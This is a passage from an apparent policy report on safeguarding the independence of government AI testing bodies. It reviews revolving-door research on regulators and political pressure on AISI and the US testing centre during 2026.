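A cooling-off period of this stronger kind would not work for employees on leave of absence, who are supposed to return to their companies as soon as they leave government. It suits evaluators who have resigned from industry, but they would lose a lot of income if their next job paid $1 million a year. A government could keep paying them while they waited. Six months at AISI's top rate would cost £72,500 in salary. Six months might be long enough for an evaluator's knowledge of a rival's newest model to go out of date, since models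 change so quickly. Her knowledge of secret test questions would stay useful until the questions were replaced, so the body should replace them when she leaves.

Rules for officials who leave government can also miss people who come back. Cooling-off rules are meant to stop former officials from lobbying old colleagues, but the official whom the Tony Blair Institute hired and lent back to DSIT was working alongside those colleagues again. openDemocracy called this a potential loophole. Senior advisers need attention as well as technical staff. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published concerns about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, taking a global lobbying role.

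### A limit on borrowed staff

A limit on the share of borrowed staff would mainly protect a body's in-house skills. At AISI, which has about 100 technical staff, a 10% limit would allow ten people on loan, few enough that it could lose them all at once and keep working.

Capping the number of borrowed staff may not limit their influence. If Tech Force met its targets of 1,000 recruits and 100 borrowed managers, about a tenth of its staff would be on loan, but they could lead nearly every team. An evaluation body should therefore bar borrowed staff from leading evaluations or deciding what to publish, however few of them it has. It should also pair each of them with a permanent employee who learns the same work, and check before the loan ends that the employee can do it alone.

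## Statistical studies of regulators who move to industry

Rules on shares, recusal and waiting periods are based on the assumption that a past or future employer can change how an official behaves. Researchers have tested this by linking officials' career records to their decisions in office. Nobody has done so for AI evaluators, who are too few and too new to the job, so the evidence comes from patent examiners, financial lawyers, credit-rating analysts and inspectors. Some of them favoured the firms that later hired them, while others were tougher than their colleagues. The rating analysts were better at their work in general but more lenient towards their next employer.

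### Favours to future employers

US patent examiners have a lot of freedom to decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave after a few years for law firms that file applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, linked more than a million applications to the examiner who decided each one, the firm that filed it and any firm that later hired the examiner.

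Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how patent examiners treated their future employers with how the same examiners treated other firms, adjusting for the fact that some firms do better with every examiner. Examiners granted about 8.5 percentage points more of their future employers' applications, against an overall grant rate of 63%. The patent office assigns applications within each technical unit roughly at random, so examiners cannot choose the strongest applications from firms they like.

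Several further results make it less likely that examiners simply admired a firm and then applied to work there. Examiners were also more generous, by about 5 points, to firms in the same postal district as their future employer, as if they were keeping several options open. Their extra generosity to future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in weak years. Examiners who later left also granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.

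The favours seem to have let weaker ideas through, since later patents cited the ones granted to future employers 21–27% less often. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and the comparison of strong and weak years relies on only one estimate a year. Tabakovic and Wollmann found no evidence of explicit deals, but their argument does not require any, because an examiner could favour a firm just to avoid annoying someone she may soon ask for a job.

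Credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely a borrower is to repay, sometimes leave to work for firms they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but not those of the other firms they rated. The effect was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

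### Officials who worked harder before leaving

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and 31% of them had joined private law firms by 2011. In cases that involved damages, the lawyers who left for these firms won larger sums than their colleagues. They were no more or less likely to bring in criminal prosecutors or charge the chief executive.

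The difference was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defend companies against the SEC. Each additional case that the future employer had defended was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood that the SEC charged the chief executive. This fits the skill-signalling account, but it could also mean that specialist firms picked the lawyers who were already toughest. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for education and experience, but those are rough measures of ability.

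They also found some signs of favours. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when the firms they joined had many former SEC staff.

The study's main weakness is that it covers only cases the SEC had already filed. An SEC lawyer could have done a firm a favour by dropping an investigation, and the SEC does not name firms it investigates but never charges. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a similar point in the New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before any litigation.

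Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that the same analysts both put in more effort and did favours. She matched the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's with 24,406 ratings they gave between 2000 and 2009 to securities backed by pools of loans and similar assets. A separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings, so she could measure each analyst's accuracy independently of the analyst's own judgement. Investment banks were 78% more likely to hire an analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above that of comparable colleagues.

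Kempf tested whether the prospect of a job at a bank made analysts work harder. She used sudden changes in the banks' hiring and, separately, the departures of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other kinds of security. With both methods, she estimated that a one standard deviation rise in an analyst's chance of joining a bank improved accuracy by 38–44%.

Optimism about a particular bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire an analyst, but general optimism did not help her get a job. Tabakovic and Wollmann found a similar pattern at the patent office. Patents granted by departing examiners were cited by later patents 6–9% more often than those granted by their colleagues, except when the patents went to the examiners' future or prospective employers. An official's overall record could therefore look good while she favoured one firm.

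Moody's is a private company, and its customers and competitors put pressure on it to be accurate. A government office may not face the same pressure.

### Job markets and legal limits

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) reports that more bank regulators leave for the private sector during economic booms. The study used more than 35,000 CVs that current and former regulators had posted on a professional networking site. Cochrane (2014) noted that about 10% of the people in the sample moved between regulation and industry, in either direction, each year.

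Lucca and colleagues found that both arrivals and departures were higher when enforcement was intense. If firms rewarded leniency with jobs, departures should instead rise when enforcement is slack. The researchers interpret their finding as "regulatory schooling", in which strict rules make a regulator's knowledge more valuable to banks. But their evidence on enforcement compares states and periods, and doesn't show how individual regulators treated individual banks. A wave of enforcement could make banks hire anyone with regulatory experience, including people who had been lenient.

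According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, which uses CVs posted online, 88% of people who became regulators in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The most educated tended to leave soonest. People who post a CV online may change jobs more than average, and those who started in 1988 and posted one decades later may not be typical of their intake. Bank regulation is still probably a better guide to AI evaluation than epidemiology is, because it has to compete with a rich industry for staff. If a body hired 30 evaluators a year and matched the 2008 rate, about 19 of each intake would be left after three years.

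Legal limits on later jobs provide another way to test officials' motives. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) studies a US rule that applies only to officials whose base pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. For a year after leaving, these officials may not contact their old agency to seek official action for a new employer. An official who wanted to avoid this restriction could decline a raise or promotion to stay just under the threshold.

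Kalmenovitz and colleagues searched about 22 million annual payroll records for signs that staff were holding their pay down to stay below the threshold. In 33 of the 166 agencies with enough data, unusually many salaries fell just below it. They estimate that 49% of the relevant staff at those agencies were holding their pay down, and that the employee on the margin gave up about $6,400 a year. The estimate comes from people paid close to the threshold, so it is a poor guide to what junior staff would do. The evidence linking the clustering to the rule is convincing, because the SEC was exempt until April 2014 and salaries there clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

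Ending the exemption also worsened the job prospects of senior SEC attorneys, and those above the threshold became more active in enforcement, as the capture account predicts. DeHaan and colleagues had mostly found support for the skill-signalling account at the same agency.

Both results could be right. deHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers pushed once the SEC had filed a case, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured how much enforcement work attorneys took on. An ambitious attorney might bring fewer cases and fight each one hard. The studies also cover different periods. Attorneys who could no longer leave so easily may have stayed and done more work.

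Kalmenovitz and colleagues then built a model to estimate the effects of other rules. They estimated that doubling the restriction to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%, while abolishing it would raise leniency by 1.7% and supply by 0.2%. These effects are small, partly because officials can avoid the rule by keeping their pay down.

The pay threshold would also miss most evaluators at the US AI testing centre. The top base salary in grade 15 of the ordinary federal scale was $23,000–29,000 below the threshold. The higher of the two pay bands in the centre's evaluator advert probably has a similar ceiling, because it asks for experience equivalent to grade 14. Even an evaluator paid above the threshold could join an AI developer the day after leaving, as long as she did not contact her old agency on its behalf.

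Stricter limits on later employment can discourage people from entering public service. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025) studied American states that limited what legislators could do after leaving office. Fewer new candidates ran, incumbents were less likely to leave, and more elections went uncontested. Elected politicians are an imperfect comparison for technical recruits to an evaluation body, who can find similar work outside government and might therefore be even more sensitive to such limits.

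### What firms gain from hiring former regulators

Firms might hire former regulators for their knowledge or their connections. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines financial firms that appointed former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. The firms' share prices rose an average of 0.6% relative to the industry on the day of the announcement. In the following quarter, measures of the firms' risk fell and signs of risk management increased, especially when the recruit came from an agency that directly monitors financial risk.

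This result suggests that firms hired former regulators partly for their expertise, since a firm that wanted only political influence would have had little reason to become safer. But a firm that had already decided to reduce its risks might hire a former regulator to help, in which case the hire would be a result of that decision. Shive and Forster studied what happened after the move, so their results cannot rule out that regulators did favours for firms beforehand.

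ProMarket's *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025) reports that firms were almost twice as likely to win government contracts after appointing former regulators to top executive posts. The researchers think firms chose them to manage relations with government agencies, and find it somewhat reassuring that the pattern does not look like payment for past favours. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a former evaluator who knows which tests her old colleagues run and how they decide what to publish.

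### Regulators who came from industry

AISI and the AI Office need people who have already worked on frontier models, so the effects of past employers may matter as much to them as the effects of future ones. deHaan and colleagues looked for such an effect among SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and found no consistent difference in how their cases ended. They used only 195 lawyer-case pairs, too few to detect a small bias.

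Older studies of the Federal Communications Commission do not settle the question either. deHaan and colleagues cite two of them as showing that commissioners with industry experience favoured the industry, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite the same two as showing no such bias.

Toynbee's *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes a newer study, which she published with two colleagues in 2026. It found that people who check companies' accounts for the SEC were less likely to detect an error if the accounting firm they used to work for had audited the accounts. They showed this bias even though they had no financial stake in the firm and no continuing relationship with it.

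Toynbee attributes the bias to old professional loyalties. Shared training could cause it too, because a reviewer who learned Deloitte's methods may overlook problems those methods don't detect. A former OpenAI engineer could accept an assumption about a model that an outsider would test, even after selling all her shares. This strengthens the case for letting former employees advise on tests of their old company's models while colleagues run them.

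The bias faded as reviewers gained several years of experience at the SEC, though part of the decline may reflect which reviewers chose to stay. An AI evaluator on a two-year appointment might leave before any similar bias faded.

The Australian evidence concerns inspectors' attitudes more than their decisions. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) used data from nursing-home inspectors to separate three things that people call capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes face in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough, while those who hoped for a future job in it tended to identify with the industry and sympathise with homes' problems.

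An inspector may sympathise with a struggling home and still fail it, so these attitudes do not show that inspectors were more lenient. But the results suggest that an evaluation body should treat a former head of an AI company's research team differently from a junior engineer. Senior people are also the most likely to set an institute's priorities.

### Repeat visits by the same inspector

An inspector can become less alert without ever having worked in the industry. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared the results of FDA inspections at medical device factories with later product recalls. The data covered 4,767 inspections over seven years, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

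A poor result on an FDA investigator's first visit to a medical device factory was a good sign that recalls would follow, but results became unreliable when the same investigator returned. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA* reports that the recall rate rose by 57% after an investigator's third visit. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), Ball said the findings pointed to a risk of complacency. The researchers estimated that rotating investigators would cut recalls by about 100 a year, or 20%.

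The estimate for third visits is based on little data. An appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality* lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 285 third or later visits, 6% of the total. The FDA may also have sent the same investigator back to factories with unusual problems, which would have had more recalls no matter who inspected them. The evidence justifies trying rotation, but a government should not expect rotation to prevent a fifth of failures.

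Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an evaluator who specialised in one could reach her third test of its models within a year. Each new model is different, which may keep her more alert than a factory inspector who sees the same production line again, but the developer's staff, explanations and safeguards will be familiar. An institute could change the lead evaluator for each developer every year and keep one experienced colleague on the team to preserve what it had learned.

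### Why the results differ

Officials' decisions differed in how easily other people could check them and in what the hiring firm wanted.

| Officials | Who could check a decision | Who hired them | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | A supervisor, who mostly approved it | Law firms that filed applications | More patents for future employers |
| SEC trial lawyers | Judges, opposing lawyers and the public | Law firms that defend companies | Mostly tougher enforcement |
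| Moody's analysts | A separate team that corrected ratings | Banks whose deals Moody's rated | Greater accuracy, with optimism about particular banks |
| AI evaluators | Colleagues, and outsiders once a model is public | Developers whose models they test | No data |

Favours were strongest where decisions were checked least. Supervisors at the patent office must approve examiners' work, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a rubber stamp, because supervisors are busy and rejecting decisions slows their unit's output. In the SEC cases, an unusually small penalty would have been visible in court records. Checks on the analysts fell in between. The team that corrected their ratings could expose an error, but a slightly generous rating for one bank was easy to defend at the time.

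The hiring firm's interest in the regulator's decision also matters. A law firm that files patent applications gains when an examiner grants them. But a firm that defends companies against the SEC does not pay the damages an SEC lawyer wins, and it may get more work when the SEC is tough, so it has good reason to want to hire a lawyer who beat its clients. Investment banks wanted accurate analysts but also gained from high ratings on their own deals, which is consistent with the mixture Kempf found.

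Dozens of law firms hired patent examiners, so examiners had many possible employers, but they still favoured the firm that later hired them and other firms nearby.

### What this implies for AI evaluators

Evaluators work in teams, so colleagues can check their work, and outsiders can repeat a test once a model is public. If an institute reported strong safeguards and independent researchers broke them the next week, its mistake would be obvious. But outsiders could not easily check a finding that an institute had shared only with the company, or a finding about a model that its developer had kept from general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

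Tests that evaluators choose not to run are even harder to check, like investigations the SEC never turned into cases. An institute could keep a dated list of the tests it planned for each model, record why it dropped any of them, and let an outside auditor read the list.

Because there are few frontier developers, evaluators are more likely to do favours for possible future employers. Among Kempf's analysts, 27% joined a leading bank that used Moody's, but only 13% joined one whose deals they had personally rated. If an evaluator has tested every major developer's models, any developer she joins will be one she has judged. Kempf suggests that a ban limited to firms an analyst has recently rated would reduce effort less than a broad ban. For this evaluator, even the limited ban would cover the whole industry, so its effect on recruitment would be large.

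Evaluators have other possible employers. The few former AISI staff whose next jobs are public went to the AI Office and a non-profit, where a reputation for leniency would not help them.

An AI developer gains from an evaluator's skill but loses from a damaging published result, so it is more like the banks in Kempf's study than the law firms that hired SEC lawyers. Evaluators who hope to join a developer will most plausibly be skilled and hard-working on most tests, with some risk that they will be gentler on the company they want to join. Comparing how one evaluator treats different developers might reveal this, but not if she were unsure which company would hire her and was gentle with all of them, as patent examiners were with firms near their eventual employers.

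Hiring booms make these effects stronger. Patent examiners' favours roughly doubled in years of strong job growth, Kempf's analysts became more accurate as their chances of a bank job improved, and more bank regulators left. An evaluation body that loses staff to a booming AI industry should therefore expect its remaining staff to work harder and be more tempted to do favours.

An evaluation body could not use its own statistics to detect favours of the size found at the patent office. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 63% and 71.5%, a researcher would need about 475 decisions on favoured firms and another 475 on other firms. AISI tested a little over 30 models in its first three years.

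A government evaluation office could still copy the arrangement at Moody's. Six months after each important evaluation, a team that had not worked on it would compare the published conclusions with what attackers, outside researchers and the developer had since found. Each serious miss would need an explanation. The original team might have missed a weakness because nobody yet knew the technique that exposed it, or because it made only two attempts on that company's model and ten on another's.

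## Cases of political pressure on evaluation bodies

Rules on shares, recusal and later jobs protect evaluators from the companies they test, but governments can put pressure on evaluators too. Most of the pressure that became public in 2026 came from the White House, and it affected both the American and British testing bodies. Officials confirmed some of what happened, but much of the rest comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

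### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run its testing centre, then called CAISI. Within days it gave the job to someone else. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department confirmed the change, thanked Burns for his willingness to serve, and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

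According to a Washington Post report summarised by MeriTalk, the White House had Burns removed when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Accounts differ on whether Burns ever held the post. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that he was four days into the job, while Mitchell's sources said he was still going through the joining process.

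Commerce did not say that it objected to putting a company's recent employee in charge of testing that company's models. A government could reasonably hesitate for that reason, but the same objection would have applied to Burns's time at OpenAI. Divestment and recusal, which can reduce an official's financial stake in a former employer, do not resolve a president's dispute with that employer.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after three months, and a named Commerce spokesperson confirmed the resignation to Axios' *Scoop*. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the department that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted both men. The evidence of an ouster is weaker for Fall. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary,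 although in April the department had called him "the next Director" without mentioning a time limit.

Arvind Raman took over as acting director three weeks after becoming head of NIST, the centre's parent agency. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none in November.

### The halt in published reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government implemented the president's new executive order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the halt, and said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

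A month earlier, the Commerce Department had deleted a web page describing the centre's testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The department gave no explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

Congress was asking about the halt by June, earlier than the August date ABC News gives. In a letter of 26 June, Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the White House science director to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Khanna's letter followed on 13 August.

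The centre still published some findings, including a joint assessment with AISI in July of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna complained mainly that the centre no longer published results on how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda. President Trump's own AI Action Plan had directed the centre to study this and to publish evaluations "as appropriate", which lets officials decide what to publish.

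Security is a reasonable argument for publishing less. The executive order directed agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and a detailed account of how testers got a model to break into a network could help an attacker. This is a stronger reason to withhold methods than conclusions. AISI's April report on Mythos Preview gave scores and advice for defenders without explaining how to repeat the attack.

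The halt was probably not meant to help American AI companies. The published evaluations that Budd cites found weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which was good publicity for its American rivals. OpenAI had also called for a stronger CAISI a week before the halt became public. Whatever the motive, outsiders can no longer check most of the centre's findings, and its staff cannot cite published work when they apply for their next job.

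### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the news site The Information, which cited a White House official. The three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the science director. A senior Commerce official said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre, which would be around the time Burns lost the job.

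In November, ABC News cited two former officials as saying that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts come from people in different positions, so they are probably broadly right. Reporters have not named the three officials, and nobody has confirmed their move on the record.

The White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had made the change necessary. Supporters also hope closer ties will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps increase its funding, now $10 million a year.

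There is a good case for giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) prominence, because it had little influence from a distance. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June, then lifted the ban less than three weeks later. CAISI had apparently tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among the president's advisers, in which the test results seem to have had little influence.

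Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. None of the news reports describes officials changing a finding. The risk is still real, because Cairncross takes part in decisions about which models to restrict, and under the reported plan he would also manage some of the people whose tests should inform those decisions. A safer arrangement would let the evaluators brief the White House directly, while someone with no part in those decisions controlled their promotion and approved the wording of their results.

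AISI's closeness to the British government did not stop its directors from writing to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November to warn that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The next day Burnham read passages to a committee of MPs and promised to publish the letter, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. But the warning suited Burnham, who was about to launch four principles for AI safety and planned to put the subject at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. A finding that embarrassed the government, such as a serious flaw in a model that ministers had just bought for the health service, would be a harder test of whether AISI can speak freely.

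### Britain's interrupted access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

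Politico reported that the request came from Cairncross's office, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. An unnamed senior American official defended the policy, saying that the developers were American and that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

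The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is exactly the time between the two newspaper reports, but it may well have been longer. If Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of the request, AISI had been waiting for at least 40 days. The Straits Times reports only that developers may share models again, so it is unclear whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1.

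AISI kept some of its access. According to the Cabinet Office, it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release in September. A rule that American testers go first could still allow this if they finish early enough, but any delay would leave AISI with less time.

If the reports are accurate, the same White House office was involved in the publication halt, the plan to move CAISI's officials and the request about AISI. This looks more like an effort to restrict knowledge of the most powerful models to a few people than a campaign against evaluators, but AISI's work suffered whatever the motive.

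AISI has also faced a complaint from Parliament about its accountability. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September. He said the committee had asked in July to meet the institute, and that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away for their party conferences. British civil servants normally give evidence on behalf of ministers, so AISI may not have been free to settle the date alone. Its representatives appeared on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

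The complaint was about slowness, which is much less serious than blocking a report. But AISI may need Parliament's help against a minister who wants to suppress a finding, and MPs will be more willing to help if they already know the institute's work.

### Effects on staff

In the United States, the clearest damage was to the centre's leadership. The centre lost two directors, and for more than three months after Fall resigned, its acting director also ran all of NIST. ABC News does not explain why others left the centre. Low pay, the publication halt and offers from AI companies are all possible reasons.

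Two sources familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that its evaluations and research were continuing as before, so the work that stopped was mostly publication. In Britain, AISI missed the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. No public report links an AISI resignation to the episode, and a gap of a few weeks is probably too short to cause many resignations.

A long loss of access could be more serious for AISI, because early work on unreleased models is one of the few attractions it can offer people who could earn several times as much elsewhere. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than the next two years "is unserious". An engineer deciding whether to leave a company for a two-year post might consider that prediction, even if it turns out to be wrong.

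Nobody has published evidence that Burns's removal deterred recruits from AI companies. It probably had some effect on people at Anthropic, who could see that they might lose a job at the centre within a week because of a dispute they had no part in. Having worked at an AI company did not in itself rule people out. In July the centre's head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

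The obvious check is to compare how many people from each developer applied and how many accepted offers before and after April. But none of the centre's teams was hiring by the end of September, so there may be too few later applications to compare.

These cases show that an administration can replace a director within days and that a foreign government can interrupt another country's testing with a request, but they are weaker evidence of how often such things happen. All of them involve one administration in one year, when models' hacking abilities had suddenly become a national security concern, so the pattern might be quite different under another government or in a calmer year. Journalists also hear about dismissals and cancelled access more easily than about a softened paragraph or a test that a nervous manager decided not to run. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that no finding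 is known to have been altered.

### Legal protections

None of the three bodies has the full set of protections that would help in such cases.

| Protection | AISI | CAISSI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | No | No, though a bill would provide one | Yes, within the European Commission |
| Fixed term for the director | None known | None known | None known |
| Duty to publish test findings | None known | None known | None known |
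| Legal right to model access | No, though a proposed amendment may add one | No | Yes |

A House committee advanced a bill in June to put the US centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer argues that this would make the centre harder to abolish, and that the stability might help it attract talent. The bill would allow the centre up to $20 million. But a law that established the centre without addressing publication would not have prevented the June halt. The EU's AI Office has a firmer legal basis because the AI Act provides for it. But the Act gives the enforcement powers to the Commission as a whole, so the office still answers to politicians.

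A fixed term would have protected Burns only if he had already taken office, and accounts differ on whether he had. It would not have stopped Fall from resigning. A fixed term might not bind an American president at all. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whose term had years left. Fixed terms are probably more useful in Britain, where AISI has changed its leadership at least twice since the start of 2025.

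A duty to publish would have been the most useful protection against the June halt. It could require a short summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release, with sensitive methods in a classified annex. An official who wanted to withhold a summary would have to give a legislative committee written reasons. The summaries would also give evaluators a public record of their work, which would help with recruitment and cost the government very little.

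A British right of access would have helped AISI in September, because Anthropic and OpenAI could have answered the White House's request by pointing to a legal duty in Britain. It would have helped much less against June's export ban, which was a binding American order. If British and American law conflicted, a company would probably obey the government of the country where it is headquartered, and might delay its British release.

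The AI Office's right of access could face the same difficulty. It covers models on the European market, so it may not reach a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organisations. The EU's cybersecurity agency, a separate body, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but still had no access to the newer version.
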